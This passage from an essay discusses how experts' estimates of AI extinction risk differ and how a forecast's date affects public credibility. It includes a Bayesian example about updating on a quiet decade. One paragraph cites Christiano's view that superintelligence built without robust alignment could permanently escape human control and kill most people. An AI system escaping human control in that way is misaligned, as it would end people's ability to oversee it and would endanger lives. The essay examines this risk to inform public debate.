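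Many people treated his post as a blunder or as an advertisement, since Anthropic was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. But estimates of that size were not new. Axios lists Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI causes extinction, Elon Musk's figure of up to 20 percent, and the estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, of a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly".

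These numbers are similar, but they are estimates of different things. Hubinger's is for extinction within ten years. Axios gives no period for Hinton's. Amodei's covers outcomes that may be much milder than extinction. The worried group in Rosenberg and colleagues' project had put 20 percent on extinction or permanent collapse by 2100, so Hubinger saw at least half as much risk in the next ten years alone.

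Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, stated his concern without a date. He wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects them to lose control of it permanently, and that most people could then die. This claim is conditional, so its truth doesn't depend on when superintelligence is built. Someone who expects superintelligence in 2080 and thinks Hubinger's decade is much too soon could still agree with it.

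Hubinger's estimate covers only the next 10 years, so even people who use the near-date argument can't dismiss it as distant and have to dispute the number. This is probably a large part of why it caused a stir. As Axios observes, AI researchers sometimes use "10 percent" to express great uncertainty about something unprecedented, but almost nobody would board a plane with that chance of disaster.

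### What advocates risk by naming a date

A warning with a date gives people a reason to act this year, and others can check it later. But if the date passes and nothing happens, the warning becomes one of the false alarms that Hanson worried about.

How much the public should then change its mind depends on how confident the warning was. Suppose a reader in 2026 thinks the risk of extinction over the next decade is equally likely to be 10 percent or 0.1 percent. If humanity is still here in 2036, the reader should lower their confidence in the higher figure only from 50 to about 47 percent, because survival was very likely either way. If the higher figure were 90 percent instead, their confidence in it should fall from 50 to about 9 percent.

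So an uneventful decade would barely count against Hubinger's estimate, but he would probably get little credit for that. Even if his estimate is exactly right, there is about a 90 percent chance that people will still be alive in 2036, and many of them will remember only that an Anthropic researcher predicted the end of the world.

Forecasts of when superhuman AI will arrive are easier to prove wrong, since people often make them with much greater confidence. If there is no superhuman AI by 2043, Bengio's 95 percent interval will have failed, and critics will be right to say that he was badly wrong about the date. The danger would not have gone away, but he would find it harder to get people to listen.

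Some campaigners for a pause in AI development think their own side talks about timelines far too much. They argue that a good policy should work whether AI comes sooner or later than expected, so a small change in a forecast shouldn't change people's plans. They have seen people abandon projects that would have been most useful in 2029 and lose months looking for something quicker, as if any work that continued past the median forecast date would be worthless. They also find that talking about dates frightens newcomers, and that opponents quibble about the forecast instead of facing the evidence.

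Others in the same movement disagree. Most officials don't believe that very powerful AI could come within a decade, and a careful forecast is one of the few things that might make them look into it. A specific forecast can also give people who vaguely feel that disaster is inevitable something to plan around. As in the earlier example of dividing research between early and late arrival, a modest change in the probabilities can completely change what people should work on.

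Both sides are partly right, because planners and the public use forecasts differently. Someone dividing a research budget needs a full probability distribution. Public discussion often reduces a forecast to a single year, and Menon and Zhang's experiment suggests that an early year may do little to raise concern. If so, advocates who build their case on an early year risk making a failed prediction for little gain. We don't yet know whether the same holds for warnings of extinction.

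If advocates give no date, they again face the objection that concern about AI is hard to refute. The estimates that Rosenberg and colleagues collected partly answer it. The median worried participant's estimate of the risk would have fallen from 25 percent to 2 percent if careful experts had come to accept a theoretical solution to alignment. Advocates can likewise say publicly what would reassure them, without predicting when AGI will arrive.
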